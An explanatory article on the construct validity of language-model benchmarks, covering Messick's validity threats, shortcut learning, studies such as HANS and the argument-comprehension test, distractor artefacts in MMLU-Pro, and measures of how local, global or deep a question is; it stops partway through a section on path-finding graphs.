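# Construct validity of language-model benchmarks: how to tell whether a question tests deep reasoning or local pattern matching

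## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's responses. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers commonly take those scores as measures of abilities such as knowledge, coding skill or reasoning. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports that interpretation. The term comes from psychology, where testers use written answers to infer traits they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence.

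A language model's right answer is hard to interpret because the model can reach it in several ways. It may work through the problem step by step, or it may find the answer in a few words next to a blank, in the phrasing of the answer options, or in its memory of a question from its training data. Evaluators have therefore developed checks that show which of these a given type of question rewards. They hide part of the question, shorten the document or rewrite the options, and see whether the score changes.

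Whether AI can reason at all is a separate matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. Models of the same generation can still miscount the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture.

### Items, formats and scores

An item is one benchmark question, including its input, any answer options and the correct answer. A model receives the input as tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and writes its answer one token at a time. The context is all the text the model can use at a given moment, including the instructions, the question and whatever it has already written. A context can now hold several novels. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, puts the input limit of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic,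 at 1 million tokens.

Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Scoring usually depends only on the final answer.

Benchmarks pose their questions in a handful of formats:

| Question type | What the model receives | What it must produce | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A question and *k* options | The letter or text of one option | 1/*k* |
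| Free text | A question with no options | A number, a phrase or a longer answer | Usually near zero |
| Fill-in-the-blank | A sentence or passage with a gap | The missing word | Near zero, unless there are options |
| Natural language inference | Two sentences | One of three labels | 1/3 |
| Questions on a long document | A document and a question about it | Any of the above | Depends on the format |

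The wrong options in a multiple-choice item are called distractors. Natural language inference is probably the least familiar format. The model reads a premise, such as "Two children are building a sandcastle", and a hypothesis. It then decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it undecided. Given this premise, "The children are asleep" is false, while "The children are sisters" could be true or false.

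The usual score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, and it matters because a model that guesses still collects points. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the items and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

*A* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*.

With four options, an accuracy of 60% corresponds to a *p* of about 47%.

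Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide inconsistency. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of the benchmark's simple prompts right on a single try. When these models had to succeed consistently across families of four closely related prompts, their average was 85.8%.

### From a score to an ability

A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who set out the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called a construct a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

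Their main illustration, with invented numbers, is still a good guide to the logic. Scores on some test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. As a bare statement about scores and sweat, this needs no interpretation. Once someone says that test X measures proneness to anxiety, a rival reading becomes possible: perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat over exams. The two readings predict different things. If ambition is behind the scores, the pattern should change when the threat is to the students' money. Cronbach and Meehl then add further findings. Test X correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, and the ambition reading loses its appeal. (Psychologists later named these two kinds of evidence convergent and discriminant.)

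Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, it reported the highest score of any model on a finance benchmark "for senior-level reasoning". The score measures how well the model answered a set of finance questions. The claim that these questions require a senior analyst's reasoning needs separate evidence. Keller, Steed and Bergman give an example from mathematics in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In their example, the claim is about mathematical reasoning, but the benchmark measures accuracy at answering maths problems.

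Writing down the stages between the everyday word "reasoning" and a benchmark score can make the gap between them visible. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on a four-stage scheme by Wallach and colleagues. The background concept is everything people mean by "reasoning". The systematised concept is a definition narrow enough to test, which might be drawing a conclusion that takes at least three dependent steps. The instrument is the set of items with its scoring rule, and the measurements are the scores. A benchmark can fail between any two consecutive stages, and a careful scoring rule cannot make up for a missing definition.

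Theorists of testing still disagree about what validity is, but most work on AI benchmarks relies on the psychologist Samuel Messick's account. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same benchmark can therefore support the claim that a model can do school arithmetic without supporting the claim that it reasons well.

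### Two ways for a reading to fail

Messick names two threats to construct validity. A test may cover too little of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may reflect something besides the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). He thinks both are present in every assessment.

Underrepresentation means that a test leaves out much of what it is meant to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues cite LinkedIn's messages telling players of its puzzle games that they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. Solving sudoku quickly may draw on intelligence, but it leaves most of intelligence untested. A reading benchmark has the same defect if every question can be answered from a single sentence of the text. A high score then shows that a model can find a sentence, but not whether it can combine information from several chapters.

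The other threat can push scores in either direction. Irrelevant difficulty lowers them when an obstacle unrelated to the construct hides an ability the test-taker has. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge written in such demanding prose that poor readers fail it. Similarly, many benchmarks require language models to answer in JSON, a strict data format, and Bean and colleagues note that a model that is bad at producing JSON can look incapable of a wide range of tasks.

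Irrelevant easiness is the reverse, where something gives the answer away and the score is too high. Messick mentions stray clues in an item's format and material that some test-takers already know, such as a sight-reading test that uses a piece the musician has practised for years. For language models, a way of getting items right without using the tested ability is called a shortcut, and picking up shortcuts in training is called shortcut learning.

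What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick concedes that this is "a tricky and contentious issue". Kelly and colleagues set out to measure how reliably models handle simple everyday tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers on their benchmark were errors of visual perception. Those errors are relevant to their construct because seeing is part of handling everyday tasks. But if someone reads the same scores as a measure of reasoning, most of those errors reflect irrelevant difficulty.

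### One item, two routes

Here is an invented multiple-choice item. A clinic opens at 9:00 and sees one patient at a time, for 20 minutes each. The doctor takes a 10-minute break after every third patient. When does the fifth patient's appointment begin?

- A. At 10:00
- B. At 10:20
- C. At 10:30, after one break
- D. At 10:40

A solver can reason to the answer in a few dependent steps. The first three patients are finished at 10:00, the break ends at 10:10, the fourth patient leaves at 10:30, and the fifth goes in. A solver can also pick C without using any information about the clinic, because C is the only option with an explanation and the other three are bare times. People who write test questions tend to add qualifications to the correct answer to put it beyond dispute, and a solver may have noticed this habit.

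Both solvers get the point. On a single item that is no surprise, but the ambiguity survives in a benchmark of any size. Let *r* be the share of items a model solves by reasoning, and let *s* be the share of the remaining items on which it finds the answer through a clue like the one in option C. On whatever is left it guesses among *k* options. Then

*A* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)/*k*.

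This is one equation with two unknowns. With four options, three very different models all reach an expected accuracy of 85%:

| Solved by reasoning (*r*) | Rest solved by the clue (*s*) | Accuracy (*A*) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 85% |
| 50% | 60% | 85% |
| 0% | 80% | 85% |

Adding items makes the estimate of *A* more precise but does not reduce the uncertainty about *r*. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error of *A* is about 2.5 percentage points with 200 items and about 0.25 points with 20,000.

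A second measurement helps if it is taken under conditions where the two routes predict different results, as Cronbach and Meehl did with the sweating palms. If the test's author shortens option C to "At 10:30", the first model in the table should score as before, while the third should fall to about 25%. A drop would help show which route a model used, which the original score could not.

### What benchmark papers report

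In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticized researchers for treating a small number of influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general-purpose AI. Their main cases were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. They argued that a finite collection of particular tasks cannot represent a "general" ability, so the framing is flawed regardless of the individual items. They still supported benchmarks whose tasks have a clear, limited scope, and wanted researchers to keep their claims within that scope.

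The most systematic evidence on how benchmark makers work comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025), which reviewed 445 benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 expert reviewers made the final selection and answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

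Reasoning was among the most common targets, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Of the benchmarks, 42.6% took data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Such reuse makes irrelevant easiness more likely, because older material has had more time to enter training data.

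Exact matching, which gives credit only when an answer is identical to the stored one, contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. It is objective and easy to apply, but it does not show whether a model reached the answer by reasoning or by a shortcut. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot easily tell a real difference between two models from noise.

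Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judgement such as "contested" is surely among the more subjective ones. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. More important, it counts practices, so a paper that offers no argument for its validity may still describe a sound test, and 53.4% of the papers did offer some evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* goes further than the review when it calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence for it. Moritz Hardt, who wrote a recent book on benchmarks, takes a view closer to what the review can support. He considers the tests fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

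Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, in which "phenomenon" is their word for the construct:

1. Define the phenomenon. Where no definition commands agreement, it helps to state what does not count; repeating a memorised answer, for example, is not reasoning.
2. Measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. If items also demand a strict output format or background knowledge, test those separately.
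3. Construct a representative dataset. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle, so success on it does not predict success with larger ones.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data, and report how models score on the old version and the new.
5. Prepare for contamination, meaning that models may have met the items or close relatives of them in training. Test for it, and keep some items unpublished.
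6. Use statistical methods to compare models, with a justified sample size and an uncertainty estimate for every main score.
7. Conduct an error analysis, to see whether failures come from a lack of the target ability or from something else.
8. Justify construct validity by explaining each step from the definition to the task, the items, the scoring and the final claim.

Bean and colleagues demonstrate the list on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems, which does fairly well. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, said what they involve and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not distort the result. But models do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that contamination has raised the scores. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on grade-school maths,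 but that more clarity is needed when people also take it to measure "logical reasoning".

The recommendations are only advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the US standards agency's draft guide until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Even following all eight recommendations might not reveal the trick with option C. An error analysis examines wrong answers, so it can miss a shortcut that produces right ones, and the checklist doesn't require a benchmark's makers to test how well a model scores when part of the question is missing.

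## How shortcuts get into a set of questions

The writer of the clinic question unintentionally gave away option C through a habit of explaining the right answer. A model can learn such patterns by training on enough questions that contain them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), the standard description of this process, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when the test conditions change.

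"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it has learned their positions rather than their appearance. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would one based on counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules would work on test pictures made the same way as the training pictures, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned.

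An overfitted rule works on the training items but fails on new items of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only on items that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is intended lies "in the eye of the beholder", so an evaluator has to specify in advance which changes to an item should not affect the score.

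### Where the clues come from

Some shortcuts come from the people who write the questions. Many natural language inference sets are written by crowdworkers, who produce items online for small payments. When they have to write a hypothesis that contradicts a premise, they often use a negation. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are associated with contradictions in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. Models can therefore often label such pairs without seeing the premise. The procedure for constructing items can also create shortcuts. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) raises this concern about fact-checking sets, where some items must have the answer "not enough information". If the evidence for those items were always off topic, a model could identify them by topic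 alone.

Machine-written distractors add clues of their own. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without showing it the question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each, it got 39% right, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version in which GPT-4 Turbo added distractors to bring the number of options to ten, the same method got 41% right, where chance is 10%. Corrected for guessing with the formula for *p* in the previous section, the share of items rises from about 19% to 34%. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to recognise the six added options. Ruling those out would leave four options, the same number as in MMLU, where it scored 39%.

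The added options have other defects. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges to look for flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the machine-written distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing.

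Sampling can produce a clue even when every item is sound. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines a collection of restaurant reviews by people who like pizza. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, though using the word doesn't mean that a reviewer was happy.

Finally, reusing exam questions can introduce shortcuts, because the questions circulate on flashcard and tutoring sites and can reach a model's training data from there. In an audit of 12 benchmarks, Balepur and colleagues found that 47% of the sampled items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were online. Benchmarks built from student exams had leaked more than the others but had fewer writing errors. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the leaked items and 75% on the rest. But the models did slightly worse on the leaked items in eight of the 12 benchmarks, so finding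 a question online is weak evidence that a model has memorised it.

### Memorised answers and wording patterns

A memorised answer belongs to one item. A wording pattern, such as a longer correct option, runs through many items, including ones the model has never met. They call for different checks:

| How the model gets items right | New items by the same writers | The same items with the clue removed |
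|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Score falls | Score may hold |
| A wording pattern | Score holds | Score falls |
| The tested ability | Score holds | Score holds |

Bean and colleagues cite a drop in models' scores on freshly written problems compared with GSM8K. The drop suggests that the models had memorized GSM8K problems, because a model relying on wording patterns could still use them on new problems by writers with the same habits.

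Memorising an answer is also different from knowing the relevant fact. The *BenchMarker* audit counts an item as leaked only if its question and answer appear together online, exactly or nearly so. A web page that only states the fact does not count, because the item is often meant to test knowledge of that fact.

### An argument test that fell to chance

A test of argument comprehension contains a striking example of a wording pattern. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two statements is the warrant, the unstated assumption that links the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong option is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*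 (2017), which introduced the test, reported that early models did little better than guessing, and concluded that a model could not solve it by looking at words or phrases.

Two years later BERT, a language model from Google, scored 77% in its best run. People without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted the result because the items call for knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied. (The best run was also flattering. In five of 20 runs BERT failed to learn the task at all, and the median was 71%.)

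They looked for words that gave the answer away and measured each in two ways. A word's coverage is the share of items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants. Its productivity is how often, in those items, the warrant with the word is the correct one. The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset. A model that picks the warrant with "not" and otherwise guesses would expect

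0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 57%.

On the test items alone, the figures were 77% and 52%, and the same rule was right only about 52% of the time, so "not" cannot explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found weaker signals in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and in pairs such as "will not".

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, with no argument to match them to, and its best run reached 71%. Adding the reason gave 75%, and adding the claim gave 73%. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71% to account for the full 77%. This calculation is rough because it combines the best runs of separately trained models, and because adding either the reason or the claim lowered the median score.

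Their second experiment is more convincing. They built a new test set that paired every item with a version in which the claim is negated, which makes the distractor the correct warrant. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the assumption that every other search engine redirects to it becomes the right choice. A model that looks only at the warrants must choose the same one both times, so it gets one of the two right. BERT, trained on the original items, now averaged 50%, with a best run of 53%.

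Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for this model and its 1,210 training items. But mirroring did not remove every clue. When they also added mirrored items to the training set, BERT scored above chance again, which they attribute to regularities linking claims and warrants.

### Word overlap in sentence pairs

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, worked in the opposite direction. They guessed which shortcuts a model would learn and then wrote items on which those shortcuts fail. The models had trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced set of about 393,000 natural language inference pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected three rules, each a special case of the one before:

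| Suspected rule: the premise implies ... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| anything made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The mix of training pairs in MNLI favors the first rule, with 2,158 pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it, though none of these pairs is flawed on its own. The 261 are also weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those 133 with a second shortcut about negation.

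The resulting test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates. The suspected rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT, the best of the four models tested, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% right where the rules work, but only 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules where they fail. Guessing would give 50%, so scores this far below it suggest that BERT was following the rules. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge", BERT got 0%.

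Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain BERT's errors on HANS. Nearly all of them fell in the half where the rules give the wrong answer, whereas crowdworkers did about equally well in both halves (75% and 77%). HANS is still harder than MNLI, since crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS and score about 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs of the same types to MNLI and retrained the models. BERT scored 100%, so its earlier failure came mostly from the training data rather than a limit of the model. But some of the gain came from memorizing templates, since BERT sometimes failed completely on sentence types left out of the added pairs. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, its accuracy where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

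### A statistical test for single words

Both experiments needed someone to suspect a particular clue. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a criterion that does not require this. Their example is sentiment analysis of film reviews, where the label (the correct category) is positive or negative. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They argue that understanding language means combining words, so in a proper test of understanding no single word should carry any information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. If the task has *m* labels, each label has probability 1/*m* given any one word.

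Real datasets depart from this whenever their writers have a bias. Suppose that "amazing" would naturally occur equally often in positive and negative items, but a writer discards a share *r* of the negative ones and writes something else. For every positive item with the word, 1 − *r* negative ones survive, so the share of positive items is

1/(1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1/(2 − *r*).

If a word starts out equally common in positive and negative items, and a writer discards one in five of the negative items that contain it, 55.6% of the remaining items with that word will be positive. Collecting more items from that writer makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it.

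To detect it, Gardner and colleagues count the *n* occurrences of a word, take the share *p̂* that goes with a given label and compare it with the share *p*₀ expected without bias:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

They applied the test to SNLI, an older natural language inference set with three equally common labels, so *p*₀ is 1/3. Testing 28,000 words will turn up many flukes at the usual significance levels. They therefore divided a level of 0.01 by 28,000, which means that *z* must exceed roughly 4.96. Here are four invented words:

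| Occurrences (*n*) | Share labelled "contradiction" (*p̂*) | *z* | Above 4.96? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 4.3 | No |
| 900 | 40% | 4.2 | No |
| 3,600 | 40% | 8.5 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 36% | 5.7 | Yes |

A search for strong associations would miss the word in the last row, and Gardner and colleagues found a great many such words in SNLI. The most statistically significant words for the "neutral" label were "for" and "to". The second and third rows show why large datasets seem to contain more artefacts than small ones. The same degree of association becomes statistically significant once the word is common enough.

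### The case against balancing everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing away every such correlation cannot work as a remedy. In a sentiment training set of four items, "very good" and "not bad" might be labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because that phrase contains "very good".

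Balancing the word pairs as well would mean adding examples of "very good" labeled negative and "not good" labeled positive, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, the text no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps the signal.

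They also doubt that a perfectly balanced training set is desirable. People interpret underspecified sentences by assuming the usual case, such as that someone who receives a gift is pleased. The assumption sometimes fails, but a model without it would be worse at interpreting such sentences.

Eisenstein objects to treating all correlations between words and labels alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label. But only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious, because changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Single-word statistics can't distinguish the two cases, so someone who understands the task has to. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that words like "amazing", on which the label partly depends, are more common in language tasks than words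 like "pizza".

Only part of this dispute applies to benchmarks. The argument about useful assumptions concerns training data. Balancing the test items, as Niven and Kao's mirrored items did for one group of clues, takes no knowledge away from the model. Eisenstein's point does apply to benchmarks. A significant *z* identifies a word for an evaluator to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is broken.

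### When models stopped training on the benchmark

BERT and its contemporaries learned each task by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that task. The same people usually wrote the examples and the test items, so a model could learn the writers' habits from the examples. Dataset makers responded by filtering out items that existing models answered easily, but larger models soon solved the rest. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark made this way, the best score rose from 47% at release to 93% within about two years.

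Most models are now tested on a benchmark with only instructions or a few worked examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky saw this as a way to keep models from learning the quirks of a benchmark's training set, since the models never see it. They warned that models might still pick up some quirks from the worked examples, and others during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

A model fine-tuned by Chandak and colleagues chose the right option on MMLU-Pro 41% of the time without seeing the question. With instructions alone, the same model chose correctly 23% of the time. That is above the 10% expected by chance, but the model missed much of the pattern in the options.

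### Available shortcuts and used shortcuts

The 41% shows that the benchmark's options contain enough information to separate many right answers from wrong ones, so a shortcut is available. As Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show whether a particular model relies on that information when it can also read the question. Geirhos and colleagues had similarly distinguished "shortcut opportunities" in the data from the way a model combines features into a decision.

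Gardner and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much models use such shortcuts. They gave fine-tuned models a single word in place of a sentence pair and compared words with high and low *z* values. In a model trained on SNLI, high-*z* words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than low-*z* words did. However, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the models may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

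Ordinary test results can also help show whether models use a shortcut, because models that use one should do better on the items that contain it. In their audit, Balepur and colleagues had strong models answer from the options alone. They flagged an item as having a shortcut only if the models succeeded without working out what the question must have been. On TruthfulQA, excluding items where the models worked out the question cut the flagged share from 83% to 6%. Ten models then answered the complete items. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, they scored 73% on flagged items and 77% on the others. The exception was SuperGPQA, a graduate-level set that experts wrote with the help of language models, where flagged items were easier by about six points. Removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. Comparing scores could miss some shortcut use, because items with shortcuts may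 also be harder in other respects.

Editing an item's options is a direct way to test whether a model relies on a shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example in which the question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw the options but not the question, correctly picked the engine because it was the only one that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle and got the item wrong.

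Researchers who control a model's training can plant a shortcut themselves. In one experiment in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the planted clue is whether the final answer is at an odd or even position in the model's written working. Accuracy on items like the training data shows whether the model has learned anything. The researchers then break the link between the clue and the answer and measure the shortcut rate, which helps show which rule the model learned.

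The most direct method is to intervene inside the model. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) studies physics problems in which a misleading cue lowers the confidence of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The researchers switched off four attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. This restored 187% of the lost confidence, so the model became more confident with the cue than without it. One head accounted for almost the whole effect, and random disturbances of equal size restored only 2%. Accuracy on other problems barely changed (70.0% before, 71.3% after), which suggests that the intervention had not simply damaged the model. The experiment covers 20 groups of problems and measures confidence, not whether the answers are right. It also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models rarely give outsiders, so most evaluators have to work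 with the questions instead.

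## What makes a question local, global or deep

To describe what a question demands, evaluators need to distinguish three properties: how far apart the needed pieces of information are, how many pieces there are, and how many dependent steps connect them to the answer. "Long" and "hard" are poor descriptions because they mix up these properties.

| Input and question | Distance between the pieces | Pieces needed | Dependent steps |
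|---|---|---|---|
| A novel. In which town was the narrator born? | None, since one sentence names the town | One | One |
| An encyclopedia article on New York City. Did the mayor win office before or after Hurricane Sandy? | Possibly several sections | Two | One comparison |
| The same article. How many syllables does it contain? | The whole article | Every word | Few: count each word, then add up |
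| Two lines of text. Start with 7, square it and add up the digits of the result. Do the same with each new number, for 100 rounds in all. What is the last number? | A few words | A few | Up to 100 rounds |

The question about the novel needs a long input but hardly any reasoning. The syllable question is global but not deep. The number puzzle is deep, although it is short.

The New York examples come from *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024), which objects to grouping tasks by input length alone. It calls the amount of necessary information scope, and the difficulty of finding that information dispersion. Distance adds to dispersion, but a fact is also harder to find if it is worded obscurely or stated only once. Most of the existing benchmarks it surveyed were demanding in scope or dispersion but seldom in both, though it admits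 that placing each benchmark involved "a good deal of subjective judgements". *CRAwLeR* (2026), which introduces a test of searching legal texts, applies the same distinction to its own data. The clues to the right passage are spread out but few, so the test qualifies as long-context on dispersion and not on scope.

Neither term covers depth, which *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measures by drawing a procedure as a graph. Every intermediate result is a node, with arrows from the values used to compute it. Depth is the length of the longest chain of arrows from an input to any result. The clinic question from the first section has a depth of four by the obvious method, which is multiplying 20 minutes by three, adding the resulting hour to 9:00, adding the break, and adding the fourth appointment.

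This depth describes one procedure for answering the question, and another procedure may be shallower. In the number puzzle, the results alternate between 13 and 16. A solver who notices this after a few rounds can give the answer, 16, without doing the remaining rounds.

Parts of a deep question can be shallow. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 does. Dziri and colleagues found that language models of the time had learned this pattern and others like it, which helped them get some digits right in products that were wrong overall. If a multiple-choice item offers four products with different last digits, multiplying the last digits of the factors is enough to pick the right one.

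### The globality degree

Goldman and colleagues deliberately left "quantity of information" without a precise definition. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) offer one, the globality degree, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the count of each token, carry non-trivial information about the answer.

Write the input as tokens *X*₁ to *X*ₙ and the answer as *Y*. Let *P* be the list of counts, which records how often each token occurs but not where. The globality degree is the smallest *k* for which some set *S* of *k* positions satisfies

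*I*(*X*[*S*], *P*; *Y*) ≥ *n*^(−*c*)

for some constant *c*. Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side sets a low bar. The tokens need not settle the answer, and the information may shrink as inputs get longer, provided it shrinks no faster than a fixed power of the length.

In their main example, the model must say whether a path connects two points in a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. The input lists the links and names the two points. In half of the items, 2*n* points form a single ring, with the named points on opposite sides. In the other half, the points form two separate rings of *n*, with one named point in each.

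When *n* = 4, the graph has eight points and eight links. In the single ring, a path between the named points takes four links. In the two-ring case, each ring also has four links. A solver that sees only three links therefore cannot see a complete path or ring, and the three links look the same in both cases. Even four links rarely help, because in each case only two of the 70 ways to choose them include the complete path or ring. The same argument works for any *n*, so the degree is at least *n* and grows with the graph. Counting the links at each point doesn't help either, because every point has exactly two whether there is one ring or two.

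Counts are part of the definition because a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can compute them easily. Abbe and colleagues point out that a first layer that mostly ignores word order roughly averages all the tokens. Parity is the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the answer, but the count of 1s determines it, so the degree is low. If the question concerns only ten particular bits out of 30, the overall count helps little, and knowing nine of the ten bits leaves the answer close to a coin toss. Abbe and colleagues put the degree of this task at the number of bits involved, here ten.

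The allowance for counts may be too generous. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, note that transformers in practice struggle to learn parity on long strings, which is unexpected given its low degree. They also compare parity with checking whether all the bits are 1, where any bit could also matter but a single 0 settles the answer. They prove that an idealised transformer whose attention heads each look at one position can do this check with no written steps, but needs a number of steps proportional to the string's length to compute parity. A question is therefore not necessarily hard just because its answer can depend on the whole input.

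A question can have a low degree even if its answer depends on many tokens. Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Chain-of-Sketch* about pictures, which they divide into small patches. A patch with a dog's ear makes "dog" a much better guess, even if the rest of the picture matters too. They hid random patches during both training and testing. On ImageNet, a model still did well with 90% of each picture hidden, but it could not learn a drawn version of the ring question once 30% was hidden.

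### When a path question needs no path

Before using the ring design, Abbe and colleagues tried random graphs with 24 points and 24 one-way links. In half of the items no path connected the two named points, and in the other half the shortest path had one to four links. A transformer trained on these items reached about 80% accuracy, which appears to show a fair ability to find paths.

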